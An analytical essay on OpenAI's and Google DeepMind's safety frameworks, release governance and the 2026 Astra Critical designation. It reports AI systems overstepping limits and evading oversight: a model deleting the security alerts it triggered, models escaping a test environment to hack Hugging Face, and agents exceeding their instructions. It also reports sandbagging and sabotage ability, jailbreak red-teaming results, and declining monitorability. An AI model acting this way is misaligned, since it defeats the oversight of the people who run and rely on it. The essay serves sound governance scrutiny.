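The clearest argument in the GPT-5 card came from METR, an outside organization. METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or spread itself as a rogue system. It listed the assumptions behind these conclusions, and OpenAI supplied supporting statements, for instance that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. This is an inability argument with assumptions that a critic could challenge, and it has some margin because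 METR expected the conclusions to hold after some further progress. METR also pointed out a limitation that more careful evaluation could not fix. These dangers also arise from internal use and theft, so if METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed.

OpenAI couldn't use any of its layers of safeguards for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released the same month. Anyone can download such a model, train away its refusals and run it where OpenAI can't monitor its use or ban accounts. OpenAI therefore returned to an inability argument, fine-tuning gpt-oss as an attacker might and arguing that even this version stayed below High.

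That is the right test for open weights, and stricter than the one OpenAI applied to o3's monitor, because it assumes that every safeguard has failed. But the argument has to hold for longer, since OpenAI can patch GPT-5 when somebody finds a flaw but can't recall a downloaded model if attackers later discover a better way to train it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: High in cybersecurity

In November 2025, OpenAI judged its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable at cybersecurity but still below High, and expected a model to cross the threshold soon. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it as "our first model that hits 'high'". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) more cautiously stated that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the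 threshold.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on each of OpenAI's three tests, which covered finding flaws, exploiting them consistently and carrying out whole attacks. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. In one exercise, it got into the system that recorded security alerts and deleted the alerts it had set off, which OpenAI had not intended to be possible. However, it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it under realistic constraints. OpenAI regarded passing its three tests as necessary for High but not sufficient, so it again treated the model as High as a precaution.

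OpenAI was less cautious about the safeguards. It had trained its models to withhold detailed help with anything potentially dangerous in biology, but in cybersecurity it wanted defenders to have many of the abilities that attackers would also want, such as finding vulnerabilities. Any logged-in user got these abilities by default, but people who used the riskier ones often had to verify their identity and join a trusted-access programme.

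The monitor caught 77.8% of risky prompts and 88.8% of risky responses on a hard test set. Only 24% of the responses it flagged on that set were actually risky. OpenAI admitted that false alarms on this scale could delay the discovery of real attackers.

Red-teamers then spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, using earlier Codex models with the monitor switched on. They found six complete jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. In a separate exercise, they found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 tries at each request.

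OpenAI's response to known flaws had changed over the three releases:

| Release | Attacks testers had found | What OpenAI wrote about them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Seven universal attacks on early versions | It had patched all seven |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | One jailbreak that evaded every layer | It "is being patched" |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Six complete universal jailbreaks in the red-team campaign, and one from the UK institute | The six were "not blocking" and OpenAI would fix them later |

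OpenAI had some grounds for treating cybersecurity differently. A severe cyberattack is usually a long campaign, and a jailbreak that works on six test prompts may not keep working through months of activity on a monitored account. The attacks in the table also varied in strength, so it can't show on its own that OpenAI lowered its standards.

But OpenAI's explanation for accepting the risk hardly changed between July 2025 and February 2026. Both times, it wrote that discovering universal jailbreaks "will be challenging", though by February its testers had just found several, one of them in about ten hours. OpenAI noted that skilled groups succeeded faster than unskilled ones, and skilled groups are the most likely to run a severe cyberattack. OpenAI could have made a better argument by admitting that determined attackers would get past the monitor, then showing why account enforcement would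 still stop them in time. It described that enforcement at length but gave no figures for how quickly or how often it worked.

OpenAI also had no published rule for which flaws block a release. It decided that six universal jailbreaks did not, citing "the nature of the jailbreaks" and the depth of its other safeguards. That decision may have been correct, but without such a rule, readers can't know whether 20 jailbreaks would have changed it.

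### Summaries of reports that stayed private

None of the three cards contains a full Safeguards Report. Each includes what OpenAI calls a "public summary" of the internal report on which the SAG based its finding. OpenAI says the internal reports include details unsuitable for publication, such as information that might help attackers.

This is a good reason to leave out the wording of a jailbreak or the precise rules a monitor follows. It doesn't explain why OpenAI left out most of the efficacy thresholds that the framework tells staff to choose, or any disagreement within the SAG. If OpenAI had said, for example, that it wanted its monitor to catch 80% of hard cases, readers would know whether the safeguards had met their target, with little benefit to attackers.

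OpenAI did share more with selected outsiders, such as the monitors' reasoning it gave the UK institute. It could also let one of these organisations read a complete Safeguards Report and publish an opinion on whether the conclusion follows. That would test the argument while protecting the sensitive details.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need safeguards against misalignment?

All of these safeguards were meant to stop people from misusing the model. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex set off a dispute about whether OpenAI had broken its own rules for models that might act against their developers.

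In its requirements table, OpenAI says a model at the High threshold for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", and it adds no further condition there. In the neighbouring column, which explains the danger, it says such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

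OpenAI used that phrase to defend itself. In a note in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it did not have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, by failing to put the required safeguards in place. The law requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines that could run into millions of dollars. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quoted OpenAI as being "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed, writing that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous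 to me".

The critics' reading of the requirement is better, because the framework states the duty plainly and the condition said to limit it appears only in the adjacent explanation of the risk, which is an odd place for a limit. OpenAI's account of the requirement's purpose is still believable, since a model that can hack but can't stick to a plan for more than an hour is a much smaller threat to its developer. If that was the intention, OpenAI could have corrected the framework before the release instead of reinterpreting it in the release document.

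The outcome mattered because OpenAI conceded that it would have struggled to meet the stricter version. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that this monitoring could not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

OpenAI also handled uncertainty in two different ways in the same document. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. On autonomy, it admitted that it had no robust tests and relied on substitutes, yet it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. But OpenAI also wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

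Apollo Research found that the model was better than any it had previously tested at sabotaging AI research in a simple simulated setting, and that it occasionally underperformed on purpose. Apollo thought the gains might weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model cannot do. It also found low rates of covert deception, and its tests did not show whether the model could hide sabotage from people watching for it.

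California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI told Nolan it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

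## Who could refuse a release, and under what exceptions?

Anyone inside OpenAI who objected to releasing GPT-5.3-Codex with six known jailbreaks, or inside Google DeepMind who objected to releasing Gemini 3 Pro, would have needed the power to stop the release or access to someone who had it.

### OpenAI: the chief executive decides

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the "leadership" that receives the SAG's recommendation is the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. The chief executive can reject the SAG's advice or decide without hearing it. The framework states this "for the avoidance of doubt" and adds that the SAG cannot "filibuster".

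The SAG also depends on the person it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who keeps recommending against launches could lose their seat within a year.

There are reasons to allow a release to bypass the SAG. Otherwise, the SAG could block a release by never finishing its review, which would give it a veto it was never granted. Delay can also be dangerous, for instance when a new version fixes a flaw in a model people are already using. And when one person decides, it is clear who is responsible. But OpenAI did not limit the bypass to emergencies, which it could have done because it already has a fast track for urgent cases.

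OpenAI promises to record the SAG's decision and reasoning, and to publish its own reasons for major deployments. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. But OpenAI does not require a chief executive who overrules the SAG to write down why. The UK Ministry of Defence does require this of officials who set aside independent safety advice. The same rule at OpenAI would still let the chief executive overrule the SAG, but would give the board a written explanation to examine.

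In OpenAI's framework, only the board can stop a release the chief executive wants. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision" where necessary. But OpenAI does not promise to consult the committee before a release, so the board may have to act afterwards. That could work for a model on OpenAI's own servers, which the company can switch off, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Coggins and colleagues point out that the board failed in its public attempt to hold the chief executive to account in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days.

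The SAG's judgments depend on the quality of the evidence staff give it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). That same week, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Under version 2, the SAG only recommends changes to the framework, and the chief executive, who also approves releases, decides whether to make them.

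### DeepMind: a veto without a named holder

On paper, Google DeepMind's reviewers have more power than OpenAI's. Under version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework, external releases "take place only after" the appropriate governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. No clause lets the chief executive approve a release without that finding.

The reviewers are much harder to identify. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) named three bodies that might approve the response plan for a model at an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The list was introduced with "such as" and joined with "and/or", so one of the three could act alone, and so could some other body. Google DeepMind did not name the body that would approve the safety case.

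Version 3.1 names no council. In its new three-sentence section on governance, DeepMind calls its internal structure "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures".

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before version 3.1, is more specific. It says that DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", while an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members only offers "perspectives and recommendations". The forum is probably the governance function that DeepMind has in mind, but Google does not say so, or say who sits on the forum. If most of its members are responsible for getting products out, its veto is a weaker safeguard than the framework suggests.

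| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the evidence | SAG | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | The same function, probably the Launch Review forum |
| Can the company release without the review? | Yes, if the chief executive chooses | Not under the framework |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | Not stated |

An engineer at OpenAI who thinks a release is unsafe knows whom to persuade, but that person also runs the business. DeepMind may have a more independent reviewer, but outsiders can't tell. For a safety case, I would prefer DeepMind's rule combined with OpenAI's clarity about who decides, but neither company offers both.

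### What changes when a rival releases first

Both companies allow a competitor's conduct to affect their decisions. A rival's release can reduce the protection a company thinks it needs. In principle, it can't affect whether a model has reached a misuse threshold, because other companies' releases don't change the baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help to novice weapon-makers against the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind measures misuse against a world without generative AI.

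OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It sets three conditions:

- OpenAI must assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

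Fortune (2025) described the clause as covering even a "critical risk" model, and contrasted it with OpenAI's earlier promise to release nothing above "medium risk". The contrast is fair, but it makes the clause sound broader than it is, because OpenAI would still need safeguards and have to meet all three conditions. Experts disagreed about the new framework, and several commended OpenAI for publishing it.

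A less visible provision, which may matter more, has the SAG ordinarily consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attaches no conditions to this. The SAG could therefore find weak safeguards sufficient partly because a rival's are weaker. OpenAI would not then have "adjusted" its requirements, so it would have nothing to announce. It could close this gap by having each Safeguards Report state whether the safeguards would still be sufficient if no rival model existed.

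DeepMind has no equivalent of the three conditions. In a misuse case, staff may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same capability level with less effective safeguards. If so, DeepMind reasons that its own release "is less likely to materially increase risk". DeepMind need not tell anyone that it relied on this comparison.

DeepMind applies similar reasoning to the theft of model weights. In version 2.0, it said it might adjust its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.1, it may do so if comparable public models "have weaker security applied". The earlier comparison offered evidence of safety, because the other models had been in use without causing a disaster. DeepMind now relies on the argument that extra security would be futile, which can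 apply even if the other models are doing harm.

### Passing by comparison

The argument for judging marginal risk is that a company should consider what its decision changes, which an absolute limit doesn't account for. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects few people. It also deprives legitimate users of the model, including those who would use it for defence, and may send them to a competitor with worse safeguards.

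The objection is that every company can reason this way at once. Each can point to whichever model on the market has the weakest safeguards, so none has a reason to be the first to do better.

Suppose 1,000 people a year seek help with a serious attack, and a rival's public model helps 60 of them. A second company has a model that would help 40. If the company had set itself a limit of 10, it could not release the model. But if it compared its safeguards with the rival's instead, it could release the model because it would help a third fewer attackers than one already public.

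The trouble is that people who fail with one model can try the other. If success with one tells us nothing about success with the other, about 98 people now get help from at least one of them. A third company can then release a model that helps 50, which is also better than the first:

| Models available | People the newest model would help | People who get help from at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's model | 60 | 60 |
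| Plus the second company's | 40 | 98 |
| Plus the third company's | 50 | 143 |

Both new releases were safer than the model cited for comparison, yet the number of successful attackers more than doubled. The size of the increase depends on how many of the same people could get past each model's safeguards. If everyone who could get past the second company's safeguards could also have got past the rival's, the second release would add no successful attackers.

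Marginal risk is reasonable to measure, but comparing safeguards doesn't measure it. OpenAI's first condition would reveal the problem if staff counted the people who succeed with any available model, but its third would not, because both newcomers meet it. DeepMind also rightly asks whether the increase in the likelihood of harm is acceptable, but in its worked example it infers a smaller increase directly from a rival's weaker safeguards.

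The comparison can also become outdated. If the rival fixes its model a month later, the second company's model becomes an easier target than the rival model used to justify its release. A safety case that relies on a competitor's weakness should therefore name the competitor and commit the company to reconsider the release if the competitor improves.

### What outside assessors found

Coggins and colleagues examined what version 2 of OpenAI's framework guarantees, using a method from the study of how people use objects, in which a speed bump "discourages" fast driving and a locked gate "refuses" entry. Their scale runs from "allow" to "demand", with another category for provisions that refuse an action. They applied it separately to OpenAI's leadership, the SAG and the board's safety committee. They also compared the framework with 24 categories of AI risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository.

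| What OpenAI's framework does about a risk category | Categories |
|---|---|
| Requests some evaluation | 3 |
| Requests some research | 3 |
| Merely allows evaluation | 18 |
| Demands evaluation | 0 |

These counts look worse than they are, because the 18 categories include unfair discrimination, environmental harm and AI welfare, which one wouldn't expect a policy on sudden, severe harm to cover. OpenAI also tests for some of them under other policies.

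Their analysis of decision-making is more useful. The only provision they classed as a refusal stops the reviewers, the SAG, from blocking a decision by OpenAI's leadership. They also found that the framework only requests accountability from the board committee. Both conclusions follow closely from OpenAI's wording.

Coggins and colleagues also wrote that the chief executive co-leads that committee, which would badly weaken it as a check. Their source is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's first members, so it doesn't show who was on the committee when version 2 came out the following year. They read the rival-release clause as support for the hypothesis that AI companies will race to the bottom without outside regulation. The clause shows that OpenAI wanted room to respond to competitors, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI will use that room.

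*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a Centre for the Governance of AI researcher, is a less formal assessment of DeepMind's version 3.1. It covers what was new, what was good and what could be better, and gives no scores. It describes the governance section as thin. The section leaves out who is responsible for which decisions, "who can block a deployment", and what happens when internal teams disagree. DeepMind says it may involve outside experts "as needed", without saying when or what it would show them. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

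### What the law requires in writing

These companies used to make release decisions entirely on their own terms. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks and, before releasing a new frontier model, to publish a transparency report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they must justify any material change to their framework in writing within 30 days.

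The European Union's Code of Practice requires more. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign it must explain to the EU's AI Office, in a report on each model, why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The explanation must cover the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer be valid, and how the company decided to go ahead. This is close to a legal requirement for a safety case, though the public may see only a summary.

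OpenAI responded to both in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which is its official framework under the California law and the public summary of its European one. The justification it describes closely follows the European requirement and lists the conditions under which the justification might fail. The SAG's recommendations inform the justification, as do those of outside experts where "available and appropriate". OpenAI will record its assessments in a model report. For models covered by the EU's law, it will update that report if something materially undermines the basis for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do. For its most capable models, it will consider every six months whether the report needs updating.

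The new document also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no capability tiers for it.

None of this changes the chief executive's final say. For details of how it governs deployments, OpenAI refers readers to the same appendix that grants that authority. The board of its Irish subsidiary will "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes, but OpenAI does not say whether that board could stop a release.

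Having two frameworks may also make OpenAI's promises harder to enforce. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach and included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". But California can penalise a company for breaking its official framework, and OpenAI's is now the new one. Only the Preparedness Framework contains the rule at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, on safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use. If OpenAI broke that rule today, it could argue that it had broken no legal duty. The state might still have a case if OpenAI had made misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also forbids.

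The reviewer of version 3.1 tentatively welcomed Google's apparent decision to keep a single framework. A single framework makes more of Google's promises subject to the law, but it also gives the company a reason to keep them vague.

### Can an outsider stop a release?

Neither company needs an outsider's approval to release a model. Outside testers can find problems, but they have no vote on release. Google says that the UK AI Security Institute had early access to Gemini 3 and that Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode were among those who assessed it. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI would set up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, but this group is also advisory.

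California can't block a model's release, but its attorney general can sue a developer that fails to follow its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company the size of Google DeepMind or OpenAI, although a public lawsuit could do much more harm to its reputation.

The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the closest thing to an outside veto, but they apply only in Europe, and the Commission would normally use them after a release.

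Any regulator would also have to show what the company had promised. OpenAI's rule that High models need safeguards before deployment is fairly easy to test in extreme cases, since deploying a High model with no safeguards would plainly break it. It would be much harder to prove that DeepMind had broken a promise to let an unnamed "appropriate governance function" decide whether a risk was "acceptable", because DeepMind would only have to show that somebody with the authority to approve the release had done so.

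## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its Critical threshold?

OpenAI's rules can require it to stop work on a model long before release. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that at the Critical threshold it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI had no Critical models in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. But the 2025 version was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

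### What the halt rule required

OpenAI could end the halt once it had "specified" the safeguards, which might mean only that staff had written down what they needed. But a Critical model also needed working safeguards during development. The most sensible way to combine the two rules is that work had to stop until OpenAI knew which safeguards the model needed, and could then continue only where they were in place.

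This is firmer than DeepMind's current framework, which doesn't say that work on a model should ever stop. But OpenAI did not define "further development", which might cover only training or might also include testing and use by staff. OpenAI also had not yet written the Critical standard, and it did not promise to get outside approval for it. Staff could therefore write the standard and end the halt on the same day they identified the model.

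### From the Hugging Face incident to a Critical model

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the OpenAI models that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services. According to the LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The attack became public on 21 July and did not involve Astra.

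OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The halt rule depends on staff recognising how capable a model is, so the same mistake would stop the rule from working.

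OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and had begun monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI had already said it would eventually release Astra.

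On 18 August, OpenAI explained its new requirements in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model. A model meets the Critical definition for cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

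Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

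OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, although it could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems and kept the model at High. It had been similarly cautious when it first treated models as High in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and had done so by 26 October, when its *Safety* news page listed an addendum to the model's system card.

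### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI paused different kinds of work at different times:

| What stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | July | After two weeks |
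| A large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | After the incident | 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | 7 August | Case by case, with much of it still paused on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | During the summer | Still on hold on 1 September |

At least half of the two-week pause came before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, so the halt rule can't explain that part. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the start of the pause to July, after the attack became public, which means it ended between 4 and 14 August. Sam Altman also gave a different reason for slowing down. He told the reporter Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (interview quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi).

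After 7 August, OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. On 18 August, it said that some Astra training and evaluations already met the strictest security requirements, while many other tasks were waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. Whether this complied with the halt rule depends on when OpenAI had "specified" a Critical standard, and it never named a date. There are three candidates:

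- **7 August.** OpenAI listed the kinds of controls it was introducing, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights.
- **18 August.** It said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, and described them in more detail. For example, staff had to isolate any code that a model had written, and design the network so that a single breach would not give access to the internet.
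- **1 September.** It explained what the safeguards for a Critical cyber model had to achieve, which was to prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

If the list of 7 August was enough to meet the rule, the rule required a halt of less than a day. If OpenAI met the rule on 18 August, Astra training continued for up to eleven days when it should have stopped. If it met the rule only on 1 September, OpenAI also restarted its large training run four days too early. The first date is the most convenient for OpenAI but the hardest to defend, because a list of the types of control a company is introducing doesn't set a standard for those controls.

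Under the new monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. It also said that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

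### The argument for releasing Astra

In the same post that designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI declared that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It had to support that claim both for attacks that a malicious user might carry out with Astra's help and for attacks that Astra might carry out on its own.

On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone still can't stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relied on classifiers that check for abuse and on stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. It said it would publish more about its tests of the cyber safeguards in the system card.

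OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. This probably reduced the risk more than any improvement in refusals could have. But OpenAI admitted that the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

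To assess the danger that Astra might act on its own, OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

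These are the right behaviours to test, but how much evidence a perfect score provides depends on the number of tests, which OpenAI did not give in the post. If Astra had behaved well in 20 out of 20 tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still plausibly be as high as 14%. With 1,000 tests, the limit would be about 0.3%. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI included this problem in its training guidelines four weeks later, but did not say in *Path to Astra* how it had dealt with it.

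As a second layer of defence, OpenAI used monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. But OpenAI researchers had been investigating why models of Astra's class had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Korbak, Wang and Balesni disclosed this in an October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers on grounds they dispute. This drop in monitorability is a known reason the argument might fail, and OpenAI's post did not mention it, although the monitors are still of some use and some of OpenAI's detectors don't depend on written reasoning. Also in October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in the internal monitoring OpenAI had in place in July.

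When OpenAI said on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient, it was still "performing a new wave of red-teaming". It had not yet released Astra, so it could have changed its mind if the red team found something serious. But it would have had to retract a public statement, which makes a bad result harder to accept. OpenAI could have avoided this by announcing the Critical designation first and its verdict on the safeguards after the tests.

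### Did the rule bind OpenAI?

There is a good case that it did. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical when it could have argued otherwise, and the classification led to measures that the Hugging Face incident had not. On 7 August, OpenAI paused Astra work that fell below the new security requirements and extended its new monitoring requirement from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools. The framework also allowed OpenAI to resume work once it had specified safeguards, so a short or partial halt isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. A company also learns things from a real Critical model that it can't know in advance.

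The less favourable reading is that OpenAI wrote the most important part of the rule only when it had to apply it. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it had almost 16 months to do so. Instead, it wrote the requirements when it already needed them for Astra, judged for itself that it had met them, and announced that it would also revise the framework. Some of the requirements didn't depend on knowing anything about Astra. For example, security staff could have decided in 2025 that a Critical model must run in strong isolation and that nobody should have more access than they need.

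The evidence supports a mixture of the two. In August, OpenAI kept the halt rule and defined a standard that the rule had left undefined, so it did not rewrite the rule to let Astra proceed. The rule made OpenAI add protection and probably delayed some work, but it didn't force the company to stop Astra, because OpenAI could decide when the standard was complete and whether Astra's safeguards met it. If OpenAI had published the standard in 2025, outsiders could have compared it with what the company did in August.

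The revised framework would be an obvious place for that standard, but there is no public sign of it. OpenAI's safety news page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from research to release. Until a new framework appears, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company will apply the rule to halt, the requirements written for Astra or something else to the next Critical model.

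### A second pause and a new goal

OpenAI paused training again in late September, less than a month after restarting the large run. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, Condon reported, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again in future.

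OpenAI began this pause because of how its models had behaved, not because a model had reached a capability threshold. The framework's thresholds cover cybersecurity, biology and AI research, and don't measure that behaviour. Four weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which has a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

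On 28 September, two or three days into the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This would require a safety argument much earlier than a Safeguards Report for release does, which addresses part of Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI developers write safety cases after the model exists.

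OpenAI divided its guidelines into technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them in detail.

The technical part of a safety case should cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Staff should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, and keep tamper-proof records of its actions. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, training should pause automatically.

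The operational guidelines would let each of several senior leaders veto the training run, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Before the safety case went to them, someone from another team would have to look for flaws in it and estimate the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team would have to reply. Internal oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee could read the safety case, and auditors would get enough access to check it. If someone discovered a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should immediately activate a plan to pause all the affected training.

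After a serious misalignment incident, researchers should run experiments to find out what caused the behaviour. Employees can request the original records. OpenAI should notify affected outsiders quickly and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

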